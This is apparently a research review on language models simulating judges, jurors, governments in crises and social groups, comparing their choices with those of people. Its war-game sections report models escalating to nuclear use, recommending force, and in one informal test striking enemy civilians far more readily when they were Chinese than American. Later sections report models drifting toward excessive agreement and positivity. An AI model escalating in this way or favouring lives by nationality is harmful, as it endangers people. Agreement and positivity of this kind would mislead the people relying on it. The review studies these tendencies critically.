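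The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming's firm rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota's standard is looser, and its courts choose whichever state has the closest overall connection to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and the injured woman both lived at the time. The accident never happened in that state, so the two courts always had to reach opposite answers. The experiment also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic.

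GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy did not significantly affect GPT-5's choices or the judges' choices.

| Court | Accident | Shared home | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
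| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 |

Across all the rows, the law had little effect on the judges' choices. They applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases where the law required it (32%) and in 10 of the 33 where it didn't (30%). Posner and Saran suggest that the judges disliked the cap because it left a badly injured person without full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so the view is common among judges. But the groups are small, and Posner and Saran accept that the data can't establish this explanation.

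The same test on other models shows why an overall score is a poor measure of simulation. GPT-4.1 chose the correct law 50% of the time, almost the same as the judges. But it always picked the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50%, o4-mini 79% and Gemini 3 Pro 100%.

GPT-4o, which scored 90%, made mistakes more like the judges' own. All 21 of its errors gave the woman full compensation in South Dakota cases where the law required the cap. In seven, its explanation mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. The newer GPT-5 made no legal errors, so it was less useful for predicting judges.

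### Law and justice as separate instructions

Two cases are too few to show that models are formalist in general. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) covers a wider range of short case descriptions, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases with a tension between applying a rule and doing justice in the particular circumstances.

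People balanced legal rules against justice, but the models did not reproduce this compromise. They largely ignored justice when prompted to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when prompted to decide by justice. One instruction can turn off the models' strict formalism, so it is not a fixed trait. Averaging the answers to both prompts might bring a model's overall rate closer to people's, but it wouldn't show which cases lead people to bend a rule.

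Katz and Zamir had slightly more success than Posner and Saran in using prompts to make models less formalist. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a related experiment on contracts in which one side meets genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. So the model's judgements can differ from people's outside court too, when deciding how far to insist on a contract.

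### Better judging or a failed simulation?

Some readers of *Judge AI* concluded that GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans. Judges are supposed to apply the law, and a defendant should not go free because he is likeable. A study of bail decisions in New York gives this view some support. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. According to the study, a statistical model that predicted the risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

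*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study takes this as a sign that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately.

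The measure makes that result easy to obtain. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gave 10 years would be 2 years above the average every time, yet it would count as more accurate than the judges. The measure rewards low variation, which would be a fault in a simulated sample. Consistency may still be good in itself, since two people who commit the same crime should arguably get the same sentence.

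GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did, so Posner argues that if the model's formalism made it a better judge, students would be better judges too. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Legal realists also argue that departing from a rule can prevent an unjust or absurd result, and that this helps keep public confidence in the courts.

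The argument from students is weaker than it sounds, because experienced judges may be better than students at weighing evidence or running a trial but still worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. We have to check case by case whether their departures from the law reflect wisdom, and the written explanations in the car accident experiment let us do this in part. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings counted as wrong, the judges misjudged where the two people lived for legal purposes, usually because the driver had moved away after the accident, and these look like mistakes. But both Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap openly relied on a public policy exception, which looks like a decision to do justice.

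Some of the other decisions counted as departures from the law may have followed it. Posner and Saran argue that South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several connections to a state, so a judge who applied the law of the place of the accident was not necessarily wrong. If so, the judges followed the law more than 52% of the time, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects its agreement with the experimenters' reading of the standard.

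The dispute over what makes good judging mostly doesn't matter for simulation. A lawyer who wants to know how a federal judge will probably rule needs a model that reproduces the judge's mistakes and sense of justice as well as how the judge applies the law. In the car accident case, GPT-5 would have given that lawyer the wrong forecast for nearly half of the judges.

### Simulated jurors

Jurors have no legal training, so a model's knowledge of the law is less likely to make it differ from them. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a test built from 500 fictional American criminal cases designed to be arguable. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants, their courtroom statements and the profiles of 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. Each case had two possible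 defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Twenty models played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, some with the defendant's statement and some without it.

Wu scored each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (guilty of the most serious crime) and measured how the statement changed the score. This table shows the results for five of the 20 models.

| Model | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | Same verdict | Average change in severity |
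|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19% | 12% | 69% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

On average, the statement made verdicts milder for five models and harsher for fifteen. A defence lawyer testing a client's statement would tend to keep it after using Gemini 3 Flash but drop it after using Claude Opus 4.6, and at least one of the models must be wrong about the same jurors.

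The effects are also hard to separate from chance. GPT-5.5's verdicts became milder about as often as they became harsher, which random variation between two answers could produce. Running the version without a statement twice would show how many verdicts change by chance.

Wu notes that the share of unchanged verdicts, mostly 70% to 80%, is similar to findings that most human jurors keep their first impression of a case. The similarity is limited because the simulated jurors had no earlier impression to keep. Each gave one verdict on a file that included the statement and another on a file without it, whereas human jurors in such research form a view and later keep or change it.

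JuryBench also measured how well a juror's politics matched the defendant's background:

background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's affinity

Both scores run from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). A defendant's affinity score represents the politics of the jurors most likely to feel for them. A juror at −4 and a defendant at −3 have a fit of +12, but if the juror is at +4, the fit is −12. For most of the models, a better fit went with a more favourable response to the statement. Fit influenced responses more consistently than the statement's emotional force or expression of remorse did. Conservative jurors also gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, and liberal jurors gave milder verdicts.

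Wu points to human studies with similar patterns. But stating a juror's politics in the profile encourages the model to reproduce common beliefs about conservatives and liberals, and GPT-5.4 used such associations when generating both the jurors and the defendants. The human studies can support the direction of the effect but can't show whether its size is realistic, and simulated opinion polls often exaggerated differences between political groups. The simulated jurors also never discussed the case, whereas a real jury usually has to reach a unanimous verdict.

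*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* is a smaller study, but its design is better for checking these patterns. It reran a published mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It varied the same features as the original, including the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting the assault. Researchers can therefore compare each feature's effect on the models with its effect on people who considered the same case.

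### Estimating what a reasonable person would think

Courts often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood. In one well-known American case, a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken a Pepsi advertisement as a serious offer to trade a fighter jet for Pepsi points. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) objects that judges usually answer such questions from intuition, and proposes that they check their intuitions against simulated members of the public. A mock trial with real people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so simulations might also help people who can't afford one.

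Arbel tested the idea on three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using about 10,000 simulated decisions. Arbel randomly assigned different versions of a story to separate sessions, as in an experiment with people, because asking a model for the legal answer would only test its recall of the textbook. No session has any record of the others, so the model can't adjust its answers to make them consistent.

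On negligence, textbooks often teach a comparison of costs. A person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. If a $100 repair would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected harm is $500 and skipping the repair is negligent. The people in the original study cared more about whether others usually take the precaution, and so did the models. The models also reproduced a surprising result about consent, in which people thought that a lie about what a transaction essentially is undermined consent more than a lie about a detail that mattered more to the person deceived.

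In the contract study, both people and models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. This is the least convincing of the three matches between people and models, because a model with a formalist default would give the same answer even if it had learned nothing about public opinion. GPT-4o's answers also supported strict enforcement where people's did not. The negligence result is better evidence because the models' answers differed from the textbook's in the same direction as people's.

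Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. This limits the proposal, because a dispute over an advertisement may depend on whether 20% or 70% of viewers would have taken it seriously. The relevant viewers may also be a particular group, such as the teenagers Pepsi was addressing, and simulated polls were less accurate for subgroups than for the public as a whole. Scholars also disagree about whether the reasonable person is an average member of the public or a standard the public ought to meet, and even a perfect simulation would show only what the average member thinks.

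### Which studies compared models with people on the same cases

| Study | People in the comparison | Same cases for people and models? |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge AI* | 31 judges and 91 students | Yes, though some models received summaries |
| *Silicon Formalism* | 61 judges | Yes |
| Katz and Zamir | Laypeople and legal professionals | Yes |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* | 123 retired judges | Yes |
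| *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* | Participants in an earlier mock-jury study | Yes |
| Arbel | Participants in three earlier studies | Yes |
| JuryBench | Mainly earlier research on other cases | Only for a subset, in a human evaluation |

The largest set of simulated decisions therefore has the weakest human baseline. JuryBench is useful for comparing models, but its 432,000 simulated verdicts can't replace a few hundred from real people who have read the same files. The weakness of the matched comparisons is that judges are hard to recruit. Only five judges considered the Wyoming case in which the law required the cap, so one judge deciding differently would have changed the share who followed the law by 20 percentage points.

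## Simulated governments in an international crisis

Armed forces have long rehearsed crises in war games, where people play governments or their advisers. Researchers now put language models in those roles. They fear that the models will readily escalate by default, roughly the opposite of the excessive cooperation that the next section describes in simulated groups. Most of these studies compare models only with one another. The main exception gave the same crisis to models and national security experts.

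### Experts and models near Taiwan

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 experts with academic, government, military or intelligence backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played senior officials advising the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan and had fired on one of its helicopters. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

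In the first move, the teams chose any combination of seven rules for opening fire. These ranged from holding fire at all costs to letting a new AI defence system pick targets and shoot by itself. By the second move, the president had switched the system on, whatever the team had advised, and it had killed Chinese militia members. The teams then chose from 14 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion. In some games China was calling for calm, and in others it was moving to control the sea and air around Taiwan.

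GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games in the main comparison. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team and then stated the team's decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 options about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for 9. "About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant. That is a loose standard here because, with 48 teams, the experts' own rate for an option could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

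All three models chose the cautious option, "Hold fire unless fired upon", more often than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system select targets for a human to fire at, and in the second move all three models were more likely to increase weapons production. More worryingly, the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels was 17 percentage points higher when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

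This experiment had mixed results, although Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites it as finding models significantly more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they wrote no discussion, and became more aggressive, and so closer to the experts, as they wrote longer discussions. Only GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. The aggression score is also crude, because it counts 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only for relative comparisons.

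The models failed most clearly in a test of personas. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and neither description significantly changed any model's choices in either move. A researcher could not have used these models to learn how a hawkish cabinet differs from a dovish one. Instructions had similarly little effect on the simulated judges, who upheld a conviction under every legal philosophy. In the crisis simulation, part of the cause may be that one model wrote all six parts. The simulated officials rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. All three models tested in the simulation are now old, so these results don't show how current models behave.

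### Advice to countries

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, replaced the game with single questions, which are easier to repeat on new models. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void because the disputed area holds important natural resources, but its neighbour considers the matter settled. The model chooses whether to advise the first state to accept the neighbour's position or to occupy the area quickly and negotiate from there. Putting different pairs of countries into the same scenarios, such as India and Pakistan or Germany and France, produced 66,473 questions.

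The seven models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models when it had two options, but it mostly chose to threaten force when that was added as a third option. How aggressive a model appears can therefore depend on the options it is given.

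The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. In the two-option scenarios, three of the models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia.

A newer benchmark from the same organisations, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, finds a different ranking of countries on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest rate among the nine countries. Both benchmarks can be right, because a model may recommend air strikes to a country with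 strong conventional forces and nuclear threats to one without them.

These differences may be accurate. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A simulation that treated all nine countries alike would be worse, so Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias.

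*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test by a writer, found an asymmetry that is harder to defend as strategy. Fitoussi told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their side and that destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The effect was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, so it can't be a fixed feature of Anthropic's models.

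A single answer is also a poor guide to a model's tendencies. In the nuclear benchmark, each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the prompts.

### Payne's nuclear games

In Payne's experiment, crises developed over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, some against each other and some against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once a side escalated to nuclear actions, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one.

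| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached limited nuclear use or higher in 95% of the games. That figure probably overstates the number of games with an actual nuclear strike, because the escalation ladder places threats against cities above small nuclear attacks. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents that followed a less extreme choice. But no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

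GPT-5.2 escalated and won far more often when the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached limited nuclear use or higher in 17% of its games and won none of the four it played against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Payne suggests that post-training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which pressure could overcome. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

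The 95% seems to contradict the nuclear benchmark, where every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to crisis questions. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. If each decision has a probability p of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in n independent decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games that long would include it. This is only a rough guide because decisions within a game aren't independent, but a choice that is rare at each decision can still appear in many games because each game offers many chances to make it.

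### Rules, training text or values

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. The side that chooses the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins. A more extreme action will usually gain more territory or lose less, whatever the opponent does, and a concession loses territory unless the other side concedes more. Troop losses and the risk of accidents give players some reason for restraint, but the scenarios include repeated warnings that backing down will bring disaster. Any player who wanted to win might therefore escalate, regardless of temperament.

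*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games that fit this explanation. The AI players, acting as two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other causes.

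A game can also lead a model to de-escalate. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played a simplified Cuban Missile Crisis, and 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation. But the model's training data probably described how the real crisis ended, so the result may reflect recall of that outcome.

In some games a language model also acts as referee, deciding what happens after each move, and an alarming description of a minor clash could provoke the next attack. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways that war games run by models can fail.

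A second explanation is the training text. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which did much to start the worry about escalation, notes that scholars of international relations write much more about how nations escalate than about how they stop. It hypothesises that training on this work may make models more likely to escalate, but does not test this. In its experiment, models played eight nations over 14 simulated days, and they escalated even when the game began with no conflict.

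The third explanation is that the models acquired a preference in post-training, though the evidence suggests that post-training encourages restraint more than aggression. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that the most escalatory model in that 2024 experiment was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings. This would fit a base model that learned to escalate from its training text and post-training that partly suppressed the tendency. But base models are also worse at following instructions, and a single model is weak evidence.

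Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral version with a small model, Mistral 7B. Telling it to write privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and lowering the temperature almost to zero cut it by 48%. The model's default level of escalation was easy to change, but these results don't show what causes it. A prompt about de-escalation could change which goal the model pursues, which texts it draws on or which values it expresses.

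### An experiment that could separate them

The three explanations predict different results when only one feature of the experiment changes:

| Change | If the rules cause escalation | If the training text does | If post-training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rewarding the more extreme action with territory | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the rewards, but describe a price war between two companies | Little change | Fall | Possibly a rise, since less harm is at stake |
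| Give the same base model different post-training | Little change | Little change | Large change |

The causes could also interact. For example, post-training might restrain a model only until the rules made restraint a certain loss. The experiment should therefore test every combination of the changes. It would also need many more games than Payne's 21. A researcher needs about 95 games on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between nuclear use in 40% and 60% of games, at the usual 5% significance level. If all combinations are tested, every game can be used to measure the effect of each change, so around 190 games in total could be enough for the three main effects. Measuring how the causes interact would take more.

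Some recent studies isolate one part of the problem. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies the structure of the game, including the number of states, whether it has a fixed end and whether players can communicate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language. It fixes the rules and nine rounds of rising tension, and the model makes only the tenth decision. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The rules can't explain that difference, but it could come from the Japanese text the models learned from or from the values that post-training attached to each language.

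### What is missing without human players

Even the full experiment would not show whether models escalate more than people. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards", but historical leaders were risking real cities. Players in a war game are not, and League and Dawson note that games bias human players toward action too. If military officers played Payne's game and also used nuclear weapons in most rounds, the 95% rate would mainly be a result of the game. If they used them much less often, that would be evidence that the models escalate by default.

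A restrained model needs the same check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the 2026 benchmark. That restraint may suit an adviser, but it could badly misrepresent a leader who might use nuclear weapons. The benchmark alone also can't establish whether 31% is too high for North Korea.

Historical records offer a partial substitute. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the models' actions with those of states in real territorial crises between 1945 and 2015. The comparison can reveal behaviour with no precedent in those crises, but real governments had different options and information, so a mismatch could come from the scenario rather than the models.

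Jensen and colleagues left humans out of the nuclear benchmark partly because experts can disagree starkly, so a useful baseline would need answers from a wide range of people. Experts playing a game may also behave differently from a head of government in a real crisis. A matched game would still show whether models reproduce the experts' choices and disagreements.

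## Simulated groups: cooperation, reputation and conversation

In a simulated group, each agent responds to earlier judgements and messages, so a default too small to matter in a single answer can build up over many rounds. The simulated governments tended to escalate, but in simulated communities and conversations, models mostly lean toward approving of help and agreeing with one another.

### How reputation supports cooperation

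People often help strangers who will never be able to repay them. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and gain a good reputation by helping. Researchers study this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up something so that a recipient gains more than the donor loses. Everyone gains if all donors help, but each donor avoids the loss by refusing. Observers then judge the donor good or bad, and later donors take that reputation into account.

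A social norm is a rule for making these judgements. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, reputation depends only on the act, so someone who refuses to help a cheat gets the same bad reputation as the cheat. Under other norms, it also depends on who the recipient was. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) notes that eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable, and that all of them allow justified punishment, meaning that a donor with a good reputation keeps it after refusing a recipient with a bad one.

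Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, calculated how often people would help under four well-known norms. Their simulated population had 100 members who shared the same opinion of each person, and a recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. All four norms approve of helping good people and disapprove of refusing them, so they differ only in how they judge helping or refusing bad people.

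| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | How often people help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

### The norms of 21 models

To find out which norm a model uses, Pires and colleagues gave 43,200 short scenes to each of 21 models, none newer than early 2025. In a typical scene, the model has already judged Mei to be bad. Mei needs money to eat and asks Liam for help, but he refuses. The model then has to call Liam "good" or "bad".

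Four numbers describe each model's norm, each giving the share of scenes of one kind in which the model called the donor good. Each number has a two-letter label that gives the recipient's reputation (G for good, B for bad) and then the donor's action (C for cooperating, or helping, and D for defecting, or refusing). One sentence in the methods reverses the letters, but the paper's equations and results fit only the order given here.

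| Model | d(GC): helped a good person | d(GD): refused a good person | d(BC): helped a bad person | d(BD): refused a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 |

Almost all the models agreed about good recipients but differed on bad ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, GPT-4o was nearer to simple standing, and Gemma 2 27B fell between image scoring and shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Changing the gender or region that the names suggested also shifted the verdicts by up to almost 10%, though neither has anything to do with the norm.

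### One norm over many rounds

An illustration shows how these numbers can build up. Suppose that everyone always helps good people and refuses bad ones. If g is the share of people in good standing, a donor meets a good recipient with probability g and a bad one with probability 1 − g. After the next round, the share in good standing is

g′ = g × d(GC) + (1 − g) × d(BD)

Under GPT-4o's norm, the share of people in bad standing shrinks by more than two thirds each round, and the share in good standing, g, settles at 1. Under Gemma's norm, g settles at 0.007/0.046, or about 0.15. If everyone starts in good standing under Gemma's norm, g falls to 57% after 15 rounds and 23% after 50.

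Gemma approves of 96% of the people who help someone good, so a test of that judgement alone would show hardly any difference from GPT-4o. Its disapproval of the other 4% does so much damage because Gemma also almost never approves of refusing to help a bad person. As bad reputations spread, donors refuse more often, and nearly every refusal gives the donor a bad reputation too. If Gemma approved of refusing a bad person as often as GPT-4o does (d(BD)), 95% of people would be in good standing, even with the same 4% disapproval.

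This example fixes how people behave, and other behaviour gives very different results:

| Share who end up in good standing if everyone... | GPT-4o's norm | Gemma 2 27B's norm |
|---|---|---|
| helps the good and refuses the bad | 100% | 15% |
| always helps | 100% | 92% |
| never helps | 46% | 1% |

In Pires and colleagues' full model, people can switch between these three strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. GPT-4o's norm produces little cooperation there, which Pires and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o sometimes excusing people who refuse to help someone good. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since nearly half of a population that never helps would still look deserving under GPT-4o's norm. Gemma's norm did badly in the first row but produced the most cooperation of the four models in its comparison. Under that norm, people who always help keep their good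 reputation and those who never help lose theirs. A lenient default can therefore reduce cooperation in the group even though each judgement looks kinder.

The ranking changes again when people form their own opinions of one another. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is bad and refuses him, while Carl thinks Bob is good. Under stern judging, Carl now thinks Ann is bad, so a disagreement about Bob can lead to one about Ann. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm falls from very high to almost none, while cooperation under Claude 3.5 Haiku's stays moderate because image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation.

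Pires and colleagues studied what would happen if people adopted a model's judgements completely. They did not ask people to judge the same scenes, so we can't tell from their results which model is closest to a human observer. But the results do show that two researchers who used different models as observers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same community would cooperate.

### Prompts that change the norm

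Pires and colleagues also added one of four instructions to the scenes and tested the effect on four models. One instruction was to maximise cooperation, given that the model's opinion could affect whether others help. It moved all four models toward image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval rate for helping a bad person rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval rate for refusing to help one fell from 70% to 44%. When reputations are public, image scoring produces only about half as much cooperation as stern judging, although it sounds the most cooperative. It is the better choice only if opinions are private.

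When a second instruction asked whether the opinion clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal, all four models became harsher on people who refused to help a bad recipient. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. When the models were asked what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 became more forgiving of such refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B became much harsher on donors who helped. When asked what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good person only 2% of the time, down from 85%.

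Pires and colleagues found that newer and larger models in most families had moved from image scoring toward simple standing. A later test suggests that this trend may not extend to groups. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge players in a three-person game, where each player can pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. Mathematical analysis showed that under the norms best at sustaining cooperation, a player should pay if both others are good, but a good player should hold back if exactly one of the others is bad. Both models approved of paying and disapproved of holding back in almost every situation, much as image scoring does.

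Background information about reputation made the models more willing to approve of holding back, mainly when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models still approved less than half the time. Holding back from a shared pool then also hurts the innocent third player, so people might hesitate too, but Wei and colleagues have no human answers to show whether they would.

### Conversations with too much agreement

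Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, compared simulated groups with people. They used eight models, including GPT-4o, o3, Llama 4 and two DeepSeek models, to generate 4,400 chatroom conversations. Each simulated participant had a social role, either invented by the model or taken from a human-written profile. Participants took turns writing two or three sentences on a set topic, or stayed silent. Most chatrooms had two to eight participants, but the researchers also used one small model to simulate rooms of up to 32.

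The human baseline was about 320,000 messages from conversations between pairs of paid online workers, in two collections called PersonaChat and TopicalChat. Bian and colleagues compared the invented roles with the world's workforce and the conversations with the human chats, using five measures:

| Measure | How it works | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Social roles | Sorts the invented roles by occupation | Too many high-status jobs |
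| Similarity | Compares the meaning of successive messages | Messages more alike |
| Keyword persistence | Tracks how long a word stays important after it first appears | Early topics dominate |
| Sentiment | Scores how positive each message is | More positive |
| Word categories | Counts words for disagreement, emotion, reasoning and so on | Less disagreement and informal language |

The positivity effect appeared in every model except o3, whose sentiment did not differ significantly from that of the people in TopicalChat. In the small model's chatrooms, messages became more positive as the number of participants increased beyond five.

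The role effect is the easiest to see in numbers. Bian and colleagues also counted how often books mention each kind of occupation:

| | Professionals | Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers |
|---|---|---|
| World workforce, 2023 | 10.4% | 40.2% |
| Roles invented by the models | 26.6% to 62.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% |
| Mentions in Google Books | 52.2% | 1.7% |

The primacy effect is the unusually strong influence of whatever comes first. In one example, the first speaker mentions a park, and the others talk about picnics and relaxing there instead of suggesting somewhere else. Words from the first message stayed important for longer in most models' conversations than in people's, though o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were exceptions.

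Some of these differences may come from the experiment's design. The instructions required simulated participants to consider the set topic at every turn, which would keep early words in use. Longer messages also have more room for positive words. For the role effect, the world's workforce is a demanding comparison because an English-language chatroom would include few subsistence farmers. A polite chat between two paid strangers is also unlikely to show much human conflict, though this makes the models' even greater politeness more striking.

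### How social desirability bias could produce this

People who answer surveys often describe themselves as more generous, tolerant or hard-working than they are, which psychologists call social desirability bias. A language model has no reputation to protect, but it learns from text in which people present themselves well and from raters who reward pleasant answers. Bian and colleagues argue that models therefore simulate how people wish to behave.

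The explanation fits the positivity effect best. In two large collections of rated answers, PRISM and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were more positive than the disliked ones. They were also closer in meaning to the prompt. A model could learn from this to stay on the opening topic, which could contribute to the primacy effect. The role effect probably has more to do with which jobs people write about, as the book counts suggest. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that all this evidence is correlational.

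Conversation can also amplify a small bias, because each participant replies to messages that are already too pleasant. In an invented example, a model's messages are 0.1 points more positive than a person's on some scale, and each reply also carries over 80% of the excess in the message before it:

next excess = 0.1 + 0.8 × current excess

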